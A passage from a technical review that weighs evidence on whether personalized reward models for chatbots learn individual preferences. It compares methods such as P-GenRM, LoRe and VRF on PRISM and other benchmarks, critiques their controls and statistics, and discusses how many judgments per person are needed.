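Three choices are weak evidence of a person's preferences, so P-GenRM can also use the choices of similar people. The idea comes from shopping and film websites, which recommend what similar customers liked. Before any testing, the researchers convert each written analysis of a person's preferences into a list of numbers, so that similar analyses get similar numbers, and then sort the analyses into 50 groups with a standard clustering method. The center of each group, called a prototype, represents a typical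 set of tastes.

The researchers then adjust the prototypes to help predict choices. For each recorded choice, they combine the prototype with the prompt and the person's most relevant past choices, aiming for a result that matches the chosen response better than the rejected one. Two penalties keep each prototype close to the center of its group and limit how far it moves in one step. Afterwards, each person joins the group with the nearest prototype.

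For a new pair, P-GenRM finds the person's group and the people in it who resemble them most. It scores each response m times from the person's own choices, writing a fresh analysis each time. It also scores it once from the choices of each of n similar people. Then

final score = average of the m own scores + average of the n borrowed scores.

The two averages count equally. Shrinkage would give more weight to a person's own choices as they accumulated, but here the balance stays fixed.

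The table gives the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model. The standard errors are between 1.5 and 1.9 points on Arena and between 0.6 and 0.9 on PRISM:

| Scores from own choices (m) | Scores from similar people (n) | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 8 | 0 | 73.6% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 4 | 74.3% | 67.5% |
| 16 | 0 | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 8 | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 | 16 | 72.6% | 64.6% |
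| 32 | 0 | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 0 | 8 | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Adding scores borrowed from eight similar people to 16 scores from the person's own choices raised accuracy by 2.0 points on Arena and 1.4 on PRISM. But 32 scores from the person's own choices did almost as well as the best combination, so borrowing mainly saves computation by using 24 scores instead of 32. Borrowing from 16 people instead of eight made predictions worse, perhaps because the additional people were less similar.

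### How much of P-GenRM's gain is personal?

Zhang, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned their own generic reward models on the unfiltered data, as Ryan and colleagues had. Here the number after each ± is a standard error over five runs, so a 95% interval would be more than twice as wide:

| Method | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic fine-tuned model | 67.2 ± 2.1 | 71.1 ± 1.7 | 63.3 ± 0.6 | 63.4 ± 0.8 |
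| Generic model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 72.1 ± 2.2 | 62.8 ± 0.9 | 63.7 ± 0.7 |
| P-GenRM, one score per response | 72.7 ± 1.9 | 73.4 ± 1.7 | 65.3 ± 0.6 | 66.2 ± 0.8 |

P-GenRM beat the generic model on Arena by 5.5 points with the small model and 2.3 with the large one. If the runs are independent, these gains have standard errors of about 2.8 and 2.4 points, so the second could easily be due to chance. The PRISM gains of 2.1 and 2.8 points are about two and a half times their standard errors. None of these standard errors accounts for the chance that a different set of 89 Arena raters would have given a different result.

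The gains on PRISM are probably real, but they may not come from personalization. P-GenRM writes a long analysis before it scores, which it learned to do from o3 and through reinforcement learning, while the generic model outputs a score directly. A version of P-GenRM that had the same training but never read anyone's past choices would show how much the analysis contributes by itself. Averaging 24 scores would probably help that version too.

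The closest thing to an other-person control is the last row of the earlier table, where the model used only the choices of eight similar people. Accuracy was 5.8 points lower on Arena and 7.7 points lower on PRISM than with a single score from the person's own choices. This drop is weaker evidence that the model learns something personal than its size suggests, because other people's choices seem to mislead the model. On PRISM its accuracy was 57.7%, lower than that of the generic model, which reads no one's choices. The drop therefore includes both the benefit of using the person's own history and the harm of using other people's.

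A person's own history may also help for reasons other than showing their taste. P-GenRM randomly picks three past choices from the person's earlier turns. On PRISM, some of these can come from the same conversation as the new pair, so they also contain information about the topic.

### A benchmark made from stated criteria

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built a benchmark with almost the same name in a very different way. They started with LaMP-QA, a set of questions from the Stack Exchange forums. Each question comes with the asker's account of what they need. A language model had turned that account into about five criteria, which people then checked. For 2,830 questions, each from a different person, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write one answer that meets the criteria and one that avoids them. The first counts as the person's choice, although the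 person never saw either answer.

Most of the models they tested saw the question and the two answers but nothing about the person. Many of them scored between 60% and 70%, and only the stronger ones reached 70% to 76%:

| Model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| InternLM2 reward model, 7B | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
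| InternLM2 reward model, 1.8B | 48.5% | 59.0% | 55.8% |
| Classifier that sees only words such as "the" and "of" | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, given the person's criteria | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

Ma and colleagues explain that models do better than chance without information about the person because some criteria describe things nearly everyone wants. In one example, the question is about a problem at work and one criterion is communication with a supervisor. Most readers would prefer the answer that suggests a structured conversation to the one that turns to narrow technical matters.

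The answers also differ in general quality. On a scale of 1 to 5, annotators' average helpfulness ratings were between 4.9 and 5.0 for the answers that met the criteria and between 4.3 and 4.6 for the others. This gap of about half a point can help a generic model tell the two kinds apart, although Ma and colleagues describe them as equally good.

They trained the word classifier on part of the benchmark to test whether writing style reveals the correct answer. They find its accuracy of at most 65% reassuring, but many of the reward models are about as accurate. Better support comes from a further test in which another language model reworded every answer. The accuracy of six reward models changed by no more than about two points, so these models don't seem to depend on Gemini's phrasing.

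Ma and colleagues attribute the gap of more than 20 points between the best model and the one given the criteria to "genuinely personal preferences", but it is closer to the value of knowing what the question left out. Each list of criteria applies to one question, so it is more like missing detail in the prompt than a lasting taste. A chatbot could often get the same information by asking the user.

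The benchmark is useful for testing whether a model applies stated criteria correctly, but the 98% figure doesn't show that people's choices are nearly predictable. Gemini wrote each pair to differ on the criteria, so a model that has the criteria only needs to recognize the difference. Real raters contradict themselves, as the small retest of ChatGPT users found, and sometimes pick an answer that doesn't fit what they said they wanted.

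A person's past posts were harder to use than their criteria. Accuracy generally fell when Ma and colleagues included as many as ten posts in the prompt. When a separate model first guessed the person's criteria from the posts, accuracy recovered and was often higher than with no profile.

### Do better predictions lead to better answers?

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether the most accurate personalized reward models also improve a chatbot's writing the most. They used reward-guided decoding, in which a reward model influences each word the chatbot writes. This avoids training a separate chatbot for every user.

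They first checked whether the combined score, from the chatbot's own probabilities and the reward model, still ranks the preferred response higher. They then compared the methods' order on this measure with their order on ordinary accuracy, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of methods in the same order minus the share in opposite order. On TL;DR, tau was between 0.08 and 0.31 for chatbots of three sizes. With no ties, the more accurate of two reward models also did better with the chatbot 54% to 66% of the time, where chance is 50%. On PRISM, tau was between 0.17 and 0.29, and the generic model was more accurate than every personalized one.

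A reward model that ranks existing responses well may not help a chatbot write better ones. Rezk and colleagues therefore built Pref-LaMP, in which a system writes a title for a researcher's abstract and the result is compared with the researcher's real title. To train and test the reward models, they paired each real title with another researcher's title for a similar abstract. The generic reward model identified the real title 85.0% of the time and LoRe 65.6%. But when a 7-billion-parameter chatbot used either model, its titles had the same word overlap with the real ones, 46.0 out of 100. The chatbot scored 45.5 with no reward model, and 48.9 when its prompt included examples of the researcher's earlier titles.

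The guided titles were so similar to one another that the reward models may have had little influence on the writing. Titles can also score well on Pref-LaMP by matching their topic, which takes no knowledge of anyone's taste. The results are a good reason to doubt that a reward model's accuracy predicts how well it will guide decoding, but they don't cover other uses of reward models.

Ma and colleagues tested whether reward models that are more accurate on their benchmark also lead to better chatbot answers. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers from a chatbot, and 0.37 when it was used to train the chatbot. They present this as an advantage over PersonalRewardBench, whose correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14, but with six models none of these figures is distinguishable from zero.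 The least accurate of the six, the 1.8B InternLM2 model, came second in both tests.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues report that training with P-GenRM raised a chatbot's average rating from 2.95 to about 3.3 out of 5. Three language models gave the ratings. The experiment did not include a chatbot trained with a generic reward model, so personalization may account for little of the improvement.

People seem to rate personalized answers less favorably than language models do. For *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) collected 550 conversations from 50 real chatbot users. Language models inferred facts and preferences about each user, selected the ones relevant to a new prompt and wrote a personalized answer. People judged this answer no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases, while language model judges generally rated it better. The researchers then trained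 reward models on the human ratings, but the models' scores correlated only modestly with them.

The errors began with the descriptions of the users. Annotators found 22% more of the attributes questionable when they were inferred from real conversations rather than simulated ones. The most common fault was overgeneralization, such as concluding that someone "is learning French" from one translation request. A persona based on three or four choices carries the same risk.

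The users were anonymous, so the judges were presumably other people, who could tell whether an answer suited a profile but not whether the user would have liked it. When annotators checked the inferred attributes, they agreed only loosely with one another (a kappa of 0.31). If their ratings of the answers were equally noisy, even a very good reward model could not have correlated strongly with them.

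## Whether personal terms improve prediction for real raters

Several personalized reward models beat a generic model on PRISM by one to three points. They also differ from the generic model in other ways, such as their training formula or whether they write an analysis before scoring. To find out how much of the gain comes from personalization, researchers have to change only whose choices the model has learned from.

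### What a convincing test needs

A convincing test scores each rater's held-out comparisons three times: with a generic model, with the rater's own model, and with a model fitted to somebody else, which is the other-person control. All three models need the same training data and the same formula. These invented accuracies show how to read the results:

| Generic model | Own model | Another person's model | Likely explanation |
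|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 68% | 60% | The model has learned personal taste |
| 64% | 64% | 64% | It has learned only shared taste |
| 64% | 68% | 68% | The gain comes from something else, such as a better training method |
| 64% | 61% | 58% | It has learned some personal taste, but more noise |

The last row shows why beating the control isn't enough. The control is another person's model, and that person's quirks make its predictions worse for everyone else. A rater's own model can therefore beat the control and still do worse than the generic model.

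If a reward model predicts equally well with and without personal terms, the raters may have the same preferences, or the method may be unable to detect their differences. Researchers can tell which by running the same method on data to which they have added known differences in preference.

### Splitting each rater's weights in two

Eldagla and colleagues ran all of these tests with a method they call Reward Basis Decomposition. It is a version of the factor design that splits each rater's weights into two parts:

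weights of rater u = w̄ + δ_u.

All raters share the population part w̄, and each rater u has their own deviation δ_u. For Dan and Eva, the imaginary raters who both like warmth but disagree about detail, w̄ is 0.5 for warmth and 0 for detail. Dan's deviation on detail is +1 and Eva's is −1. Setting the deviations to zero leaves a generic model trained on exactly the same data, which makes it a fair baseline.

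The features come from Skywork-Reward, an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters. It represents each prompt and response as a list of 4,096 numbers, e(x, y). The score that rater u gives a response is

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δ_u),

where V is a table with up to 20 columns, one for each feature. Skywork-Reward itself stays frozen, so training adjusts only V, w̄ and the deviations. One penalty limits the size of the population part and another limits the deviations. Eldagla and colleagues chose the strengths of both by accuracy on separate validation data. The strongest penalty on the deviations came out best, although the settings they compared differed by only about 0.1 points.

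### What the deviations add

On Community Alignment, the population part alone was about 67% accurate, three points better than Skywork-Reward, and adding the personal deviations lowered accuracy by only 0.07 points. A rater's own model predicted their preferences no better than a randomly chosen other rater's model did.

An overly strong penalty could have produced this result by shrinking the deviations, so Eldagla and colleagues repeated the fit with nine penalty strengths, including zero. With no penalty, the deviations lowered accuracy by 0.12 points, with a standard deviation of 0.24. They also found no gain among the raters with the most data, the 141 with at least 200 pairs and the 37 with at least 250.

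Topic overlap between the training and test pairs is unlikely to have hidden a gain from personal terms. The researchers held out individual turns of conversations, so a rater's training and test pairs could come from the same conversation. A personal model could have benefited from knowing the topic, which would have made the gain look larger.

The test is precise enough to rule out an average gain well above one point, but it could miss a gain of a few tenths. Its 9,010 held-out pairs come from only about 3,000 separate choices, because each choice among four responses supplies three pairs. If the deviations changed the prediction on 5% of these choices, chance alone would move the measured gain by about 0.4 points on a single split of the data.

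An average can also hide large gains for a few raters with unusual tastes. If one rater in 20 gained ten points and nobody else gained anything, the average gain would be half a point, which this test would barely detect.

On PRISM, fitting the population part raised accuracy from 59.0% to 63.3%, and a person's own model again predicted their preferences no better than another person's model did. This is weaker evidence against personal terms than the Community Alignment result, because PRISM participants gave so few judgments that a real difference in taste would be harder to learn.

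The taste that raters share within a dataset doesn't carry over well to other people. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the population part on PRISM and applied it to Community Alignment, where it was right 59.8% of the time. On the same pairs, Skywork-Reward reached 63.6% with no further training, and a population part fitted on Community Alignment reached 70.5%. The two datasets differ in their participants and in the kinds of response they contain, so part of this shared taste may depend on the responses.

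The 70.5% figure comes from one split and a different fit from those that averaged 67%. The gap between the two figures is larger than the 3-point gain from the population part, so comparisons between separately fitted models need more caution than comparisons within one fit, such as testing the same model with and without the deviations.

### Planted tastes

To check that the method can find personal taste, Eldagla and colleagues tested it on their 60 simulated raters, who all judged responses from the same pool of 1,200. For 37% of the distinct pairs, one rater preferred the first response and another preferred the second, so no single scoring rule could fit everybody. These are the results on one split of the data:

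| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, no further training | 48.0% |
| One scoring rule for everyone | 52.2% |
| Another rater's rule | 57.7% |
| The rater's own rule | 91.1% |
| The rater's true, planted taste | 100% |

The rater's own rule beat another rater's by 33 points here and by an average of 40 points over four runs. On the real datasets, the difference was about zero.

A second experiment added an artificial preference to the PRISM data itself. For each pair, the researchers took the difference between the lists of numbers for the chosen and rejected responses, then replaced its component along one direction with a signal of a fixed size. The signal pointed one way for half the raters and the opposite way for the rest. With 15 pairs per rater, the raters' own rules reached 88%, while a single rule for everyone reached 57%. Without the added signal, the raters' own rules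 reached only 54%, and the single rule still reached 57%.

The PRISM experiment shows that 15 pairs are enough to detect a strong taste, but both planted signals were very strong. The weaker one was half as long as the typical difference between two responses. If that difference were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, its component in any one direction would be 1/64 of its length, so the weaker signal would be 32 times the usual amount. The stronger signal was eight times larger still. Real tastes probably lie between zero and the weaker signal, a range the experiment did not test.

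Both experiments also planted tastes in the form that the method assumes. Each simulated rater's taste is a weighted sum of directions in Skywork-Reward's own representation, which is why the true taste predicts every choice. The raters never contradict themselves, and the researchers left out pairs that a rater would find nearly equal. Even so, the method's estimate was closer to the rater's own planted taste than to anyone else's for only about half of the simulated raters.

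The planted-taste tests make it unlikely that the result on real raters comes from a broken method, or that many PRISM or Community Alignment raters have strong, opposed tastes of this simple kind. Raters could still have weak tastes, or tastes that a weighted sum can't express, as Eldagla and colleagues note in their list of limitations.

### One frozen model, linear terms and 200 raters

A serious objection is that the frozen reward model, Skywork-Reward, may poorly represent the qualities on which people disagree, because it was trained to predict what people prefer in general. If it barely distinguishes a reply that draws on religious faith from an equally well-written secular one, no set of personal weights could recover a rater's preference for one of them, however many choices the rater made. Planted tastes can't test this, because the researchers built them from differences that the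 model does represent.

Freezing the model doesn't seem to reduce accuracy on shared taste much. *PEBS* reports 64.00% accuracy on unseen PRISM raters for a generic model that Arnav Raj fine-tuned from a 7-billion-parameter language model. This is close to the population part's 63.3%, although the test pairs differ. But this result is weak evidence about individual taste. To test that, someone would have to train the features on choices labelled with the rater's identity and repeat the three-way comparison.

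The personal terms are also linear, so, like other factor models, they poorly fit raters who like medium-length answers best, or who want short answers to factual questions and long answers to questions about personal problems. P-GenRM writes new criteria for each prompt, so it could represent these preferences more easily, which may partly explain its gain on PRISM.

The choice of raters matters too. Eldagla and colleagues kept only English-language comparisons, so their data mostly leave out people in France, Italy and Brazil, along with any differences in taste between them and the other raters. The researchers also sampled only 200 of the eligible raters to save computing costs.

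However, Community Alignment should have been a good dataset for finding differences between raters, because its responses vary more than ordinary chatbot answers. To study the population part, Eldagla and colleagues also fitted a larger group of all 941 eligible raters with at least 100 pairs. Each rater's own rule was nearly the same as the population's in that group too.

A broader test would be cheap. All of the project's GPU work cost less than $15, and once the lists of numbers exist, each fit takes about three minutes on a CPU. Repeating the comparison with several frozen models and all five countries would answer two of these objections, but not the one about the linear form.

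### The formatting flaw in LoRe's code

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) claims the largest gain on PRISM. Its personalized model reached 71.0% accuracy, against 62.5% for a generic model, with fewer than four training examples per rater on average. The personalized model was equally accurate for seen and unseen raters.

The code that Bose and colleagues released has the formatting flaw that Eldagla and colleagues found. It puts brackets and quotation marks around every rejected response, so "Gold suits her" becomes ['Gold suits her']. All the model's features ended up detecting these marks.

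Correcting the flaw cut held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%. Skywork-Reward gets about 59% on PRISM with no further training, so both figures presumably refer to that dataset. Eldagla and colleagues also dropped 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns because they had no rejected response. The code had stored each missing response as an empty pair of brackets.

They corrected another error in the same code. LoRe has an optional penalty that keeps its features close to the existing reward model's scoring rule. The code loaded that model without its final scoring layer, then used a column of numbers from an internal layer as if it were the scoring rule. The penalty therefore pulled the features towards an arbitrary target, and any comparison with the "existing reward model" used the same arbitrary numbers.

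According to Eldagla and colleagues, Bose and colleagues indicated in private correspondence that the preprocessing bug had affected LoRe's published accuracies. Readers can't check that correspondence, and although the bug explains what the released code does, it doesn't seem to fully explain the published results. A generic model could have used the brackets too, but Bose and colleagues report only 62.5% for theirs, and their personalized model's 71.0% is also far below 98%.

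Two other groups have since run LoRe on PRISM: Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, and Lee and colleagues. Neither found a gain:

| Who ran LoRe | Model not trained on PRISM | Generic model trained on PRISM | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 58.0% | 62.5% | 71.0% |
| Cai and colleagues | 59.5% | 64.4% | 63.0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.0% |
| Eldagla and colleagues, corrected data | 59.0% | 63.3% | About 59% |

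The four groups prepared the pairs differently, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. The last row also combines separate fits. Still, only the original paper reports the 8.5-point gain.

LoRe's gain on TL;DR also shrank in a later test, but for a different reason. With 100 training choices from each of 20 workers, Bose and colleagues reported 65.6% accuracy for LoRe and 60.0% for the generic model. Cai and colleagues used the same number of workers and choices and got 68.3% and 67.8%. Their generic model was more accurate than LoRe had been in the original paper, so most of the original gain probably came from a weak baseline.

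Eldagla and colleagues' comparison of LoRe with their own method is less informative. On Community Alignment, LoRe was right on 99.5% of its training pairs but only 61% of held-out pairs, which suggests it had memorized the training data. They had switched off LoRe's penalty and described this as the setting most favorable to it. That is surprising, because LoRe did three points worse than the existing reward model, and the penalty would have pulled it towards that model.

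### Meta reward modeling

Cai and colleagues also propose a method of their own, meta reward modeling, and report that it beats the generic model on PRISM. It uses the factor design with only two features. What it changes is the starting point for a rater's weights. During training, it repeats three steps:

1. Start a rater at the shared starting weights and adjust them once, using a tenth of that rater's choices.
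2. Use the adjusted weights to predict the rater's other choices.
3. Change the shared starting weights and the features so that, after the same single adjustment, the predictions in step 2 would have been better.

The method therefore looks for starting weights from which one small adjustment helps as much as possible. It also gives more influence in step 3 to raters whose choices it predicted badly.

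The paper's best accuracy on PRISM is 65.3%, against 64.4% for the generic model. But that result uses a newer version of Skywork-Reward than the generic model apparently did, and the newer version scores 0.8 points higher on PRISM before any training. With the older version, meta reward modeling reached 64.9%, half a point above the generic model. On TL;DR, where each rater supplied more choices, the equivalent gain was 1.0 to 1.2 points. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that most of the earlier personalized methods they tested improved little on the generic model.

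Some of the half-point gain may not come from modeling individual taste. When Cai and colleagues removed the extra influence that training gives to badly predicted raters, accuracy on PRISM fell to 64.5%, about level with the generic model. A developer could also give those raters extra influence when training a generic model. Scoring the same pairs with the shared starting weights, before they are adjusted to each person, would show how much that adjustment contributes.

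Cai and colleagues also report accuracy for the raters whom the method predicts worst, and describe such people as having unique or inconsistent preferences. Luck could produce the same figures. Suppose everyone's choices are equally predictable, at 65%, and each rater has nine test pairs, about the number in Lee and colleagues' similar split of PRISM. Some raters will still have a run of wrong predictions:

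| Group of seen raters | Reported accuracy | Expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 37.9% | 37% |
| Worst 20% | 43.4% | 42% |
| Worst 50% | 52.8% | 53% |

The close match doesn't prove that PRISM raters are all equally predictable, since the number of test pairs is assumed and varies from person to person. But it means these figures aren't evidence of a group with unusual tastes. To find such a group, researchers would have to identify the badly predicted raters on one set of pairs and check whether the method also predicts them badly on another.

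### Variational reward factorization

Lee and colleagues' method, variational reward factorization (VRF), scored 1.7 points higher than a generic model on PRISM. Without its more cautious version of the Bradley–Terry formula, VRF did worse than the generic model.

Other results in the same paper suggest that much of the improvement comes from the caution itself. Lee and colleagues found that, on PRISM, the generic model's predicted probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 8.4 points on average, and VRF's by 2.7. The generic model was therefore badly calibrated, and methods that prevent overconfidence during training can also improve accuracy.

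VRF's gain also depends on a term in its training formula that keeps the features different from one another. Without that term, accuracy was 58.2%, again below the generic model's 60.1%. This could mean that the model needs distinct features to represent distinct tastes, or that the method is hard to train and needs all its parts to work well.

VRF doesn't use a frozen model, so it avoids one of the main objections to the result from Eldagla and colleagues. In their main tests, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned all of a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. When they moved to a model with 8 billion, VRF's accuracy on PRISM rose only from 60.9% to 61.6%. *PEBS* reports that its generic model gained about three points from a similar increase, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A generic model might therefore catch up with VRF at the larger size, but the two papers use different pairs, and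 Lee and colleagues varied model size only for VRF.

The formatting flaw in LoRe's code is unlikely to explain either of these later gains. Lee and colleagues describe building their own pairs from the highest- and lowest-rated responses in each set. Cai and colleagues filter and split the raters as Bose and colleagues did, but may not have used the same files. In both papers the generic model reached only 60% to 64% on PRISM, whereas a model trained on the faulty files should have reached nearly 98%.

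Meta reward modeling and VRF therefore remain possible exceptions to the result from Eldagla and colleagues, with gains of 0.5 and 1.7 points on PRISM. An other-person control would be easy to add to both. For VRF, it would mean scoring each rater's pairs with a distribution inferred from someone else's choices. If accuracy stayed at 61.8%, the gain would come from the training method. If accuracy fell below the generic model's 60.1%, at least part of the gain would be personal.

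## How many judgments per person are needed

Personalized models may gain little on PRISM because most participants supply too few usable pairs, only about 15 to 20 each. More judgments could help both when a developer trains the shared part of a model on many raters' choices and when the developer then fits a small personal part to each new user. Theory gives some guidance on how to allocate a budget in the first stage. For the second, researchers have measured accuracy after anywhere from one judgment to several hundred, and their results conflict.

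### Many raters or many judgments from each

Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on how far a model's results on its training data can mislead a developer. Suppose m raters each supply n judgments. Then, with probability 1 − δ,

gap ≤ (1 / 3m) × [ g + √( g² + 18 × g × m × (W/n + B) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ).

The gap is the difference between the model's average penalty on the training judgments and its average penalty over the whole population, with penalties rescaled to run from 0 to 1. W is the variance of the penalty among judgments by the same rater, averaged over raters. B is the variance of the average penalty from one rater to the next. If δ is 5%, g is about 3.7.

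As n grows with m fixed, W/n shrinks towards zero but B doesn't change, so the bound levels off above zero. As m grows, the bound shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√m, even if each rater judges only one pair. Collecting a thousand judgments from each of ten people therefore gives precise estimates for those ten people but poor estimates for everyone else.

The table spreads 10,000 judgments in four ways, using invented values of 0.04 for W and 0.01 for B:

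| Raters (m) | Judgments from each (n) | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.273 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

With 100 raters, even unlimited judgments from each would lower the bound only to 0.042. Barreto and colleagues conclude that the best use of a fixed budget is to collect one judgment from each rater, but acknowledge that recruiting so many people isn't always feasible.

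Following this advice literally would defeat personalization. If each rater judges only one pair, the rater's identifier doesn't link that judgment to any others, so the data are no better than anonymous data. The bound limits the gap between training and population results, but that gap can also be small for a model that has learned nothing about individuals.

Barreto and colleagues avoid this problem when they apply the bound to their own model. They treat fitting a person's weights as part of the model's calculation. For each rater, the model draws a few judgments, fits the weights to them and predicts another judgment. Each rater therefore has to supply the judgments used for fitting plus at least one more. With ten judgments for fitting, a budget of 10,000 judgments would cover about 900 raters with 11 judgments each.

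By this standard, PRISM's 1,500 participants, who gave a median of 19 sets of ratings, are a good source for learning shared features, while the five busiest TL;DR workers are a poor source even though they made thousands of choices each.

### Fitting one new person

The advantage of many raters under the bound applies only to the first stage. After training, the features stay fixed and only one person's weights remain to be estimated, so more judgments from other people no longer help.

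The same formula covers this case if the population is one person. B is then zero, because there is nobody else to differ from, and the bound falls steadily as the person gives more judgments. But it is too loose to be useful in practice. With the same invented value of W, ten judgments would give a bound of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tighter bounds exist for logistic regression, which is how reward-feature models fit a new person's weights, but the number of judgments a real person needs has to come from experiments.

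These are the main results for new raters, or for raters with very short histories:

| Method | Raters | Judgments per person | Result | Generic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM, Barreto and colleagues | Simulated | 10 | 70.5% accuracy | 62.6% |
| RFM | Simulated | 30 | Good adaptation, with slight gains from further judgments | Less accurate |
| GPO, tested by Dong and colleagues | Simulated | 30 | 83% accuracy | 74% |
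| GPO | Simulated | 30 to 300 | Approaches separate models trained on full data | 74% |
| PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues | Simulated | Fewer than 10 | ROC AUC 10–15% higher than the generic model's | – |
| P-GenRM, Zhang and colleagues | Real, filtered Arena data | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 59.8%, 64.6%, 72.7%, 72.5% | 67.2% |
| Reward Basis Decomposition, Eldagla and colleagues | Real, Community Alignment | 5, 10, 25, 50 | 65.4%, 65.5%, 66.3%, 66.1% | 66.6% |

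ROC AUC measures how well a model's scores separate preferred responses from rejected ones. Guessing gives 50% on both ROC AUC and accuracy, but the two measures are not interchangeable.

In the table, all the clear gains from ten to 30 judgments come from simulated raters, including PReF's on PRISM, where language models supplied the labels. Shenfeld and colleagues found that PReF's answers beat unpersonalized ones 76.7% of the time after five of these simulated judgments and 80.2% after ten. Answers that followed the participants' own written instructions won 61.9% of the time. A language model judged both comparisons, so they don't show that the participants themselves would agree. In the experiment with 28 volunteers, people preferred PReF's answers to GPT-4o's 67% of the time after 15 judgments each, but the experiment didn't include a generic reward model for comparison.

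The number of judgments needed per person also depends on how many weights the model has to fit. With 40 judgments per person, Shenfeld and colleagues gained little from using more than about six features. Barreto and colleagues needed 32 features for simulated raters with 13 independent likes and dislikes.

### Two curves from real raters

Eldagla and colleagues tested adaptation by fitting their model to 140 raters and keeping the shared part fixed. They then estimated a personal deviation for each of 60 other raters from 5, 10, 25 or 50 pairs. The changes in accuracy, compared with giving the new rater the population's weights, were:

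| Pairs from the new rater | Change in accuracy, in points | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.24 | 1.29 |
| 10 | −1.14 | 0.97 |
| 25 | −0.34 | 0.36 |
| 50 | −0.53 | 0.34 |

The losses are about as large as the spread, so they may be partly chance. None of the four sizes showed a gain. The population's weights alone beat the existing reward model by 2.9 points for these 60 raters, none of whom had taken part in training.

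The losses at five and ten pairs may also reflect too little shrinkage. In training, Eldagla and colleagues average the Bradley–Terry penalty over all judgments and add a penalty on the size of the deviations. If they used the same formula for adaptation, a person with five pairs would get about as much shrinkage as a person with 50. Stronger shrinkage for the smaller samples would probably have brought the losses closer to zero, but it could not have produced a gain unless there was some personal taste to learn.

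P-GenRM's accuracy rises steeply with the number of choices per person, then levels off. Zhang and colleagues argue that three choices are the minimum for judging whether a preference is consistent, because one could be a one-off and two are too few to form a pattern. They trained a separate 8-billion-parameter model for each number of choices.

A simpler explanation is that the curve mostly reflects how well each training run went. The generic model reached 67.2% on the same benchmark without using any past choices. The P-GenRM models given one and two choices had more information but scored 7.4 and 2.6 points lower, so their accuracy doesn't show how much a person's first choices reveal. Accuracy then rose eight points from two choices to three and didn't improve with a fourth. That pattern is also hard to explain as steady learning about someone's taste, though each figure has a standard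 error of about two points.

A more informative curve would start at zero choices, with a model trained the same way but given no one's history. Comparing it with the model given three choices would show how much those choices help. Without this baseline, the three-choice result shows that P-GenRM can beat a generic model when given a short history, but not that three choices are enough to learn a person's preferences.

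Zhang and colleagues also tested P-GenRM on people with little history in LaMP-QA, the set of forum questions used to build Personalized RewardBench. Each reward model read three of a person's earlier interactions and scored answers by six language models. The researchers compared the resulting ranking of the six models with a ranking by three AI judges that were told what the person had asked for. Averaged over three subject categories, the rank correlation was 0.638 for P-GenRM and 0.619 for a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. Swapping two neighbors in a ranking of six changes the correlation by 0.057, so the difference between the averages equals one swap in one category.

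### Why the curves disagree

Strong tastes take few judgments to learn, while weak ones take many and bring little gain once learned. Suppose every pair contains a longer and a shorter response. Among raters, 70% lean towards longer responses and 30% towards shorter ones. A generic model always predicts the longer response. A personal model predicts whichever kind the person has picked more often so far:

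| Judgments so far | Accuracy if people follow their taste 90% of the time | Accuracy if they follow it 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None (generic model) | 66.0% | 54.0% |
| 1 | 82.0% | 52.0% |
| 5 | 89.3% | 53.7% |
| 25 | 90.0% | 56.9% |
| 101 | 90.0% | 59.6% |

When a person's tastes are strong, the personal model beats the generic one by 16 points after a single judgment. When they are weak, the personal model does worse than the generic one until the person has made seven judgments, and after 101 it is ahead by less than six points. Real people have more than one taste, and most pairs of responses differ in several ways, so learning a real person's tastes would take more judgments than in either column.

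The experiments with simulated raters resemble the middle column. Barreto and colleagues simulated raters who never contradict themselves. Eldagla and colleagues planted strong preferences in PRISM and recovered them from 15 pairs per person. Their results for real raters look more like the start of the last column, except that accuracy never overtakes the generic model's. It also didn't overtake the generic model's for raters in the training data who had at least 250 pairs.

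Inconsistent choices have the same effect as weak preferences. In the small retest of ChatGPT users, people repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. An occasional reversal matters little among 100 choices, but among five it can change the preferences the model infers.

Filtering probably explains part of the gap between the two curves from real raters. PersonalRewardBench, which supplied the Arena pairs for P-GenRM, keeps mainly pairs that language models disagreed about. If people's tastes also differ on these pairs, each past choice reveals more about the person and each test pair leaves more room for improvement. Eldagla and colleagues did not select pairs for disagreement, although they included only raters with English comparisons and at least 50 usable pairs. Filtering can't explain the whole gap, though, because the P-GenRM models with one and two choices both did worse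 than the generic model on the filtered data.

How much a new person's judgments help also depends on the form of the model. Eldagla and colleagues fit a weighted sum of features shaped by the first 140 raters. If those features represent only what the raters had in common, no number of judgments from a new person can reveal what sets that person apart. Consistent with this, refitting the last layer of a generic model to each person barely helped in Barreto and colleagues' simulation.

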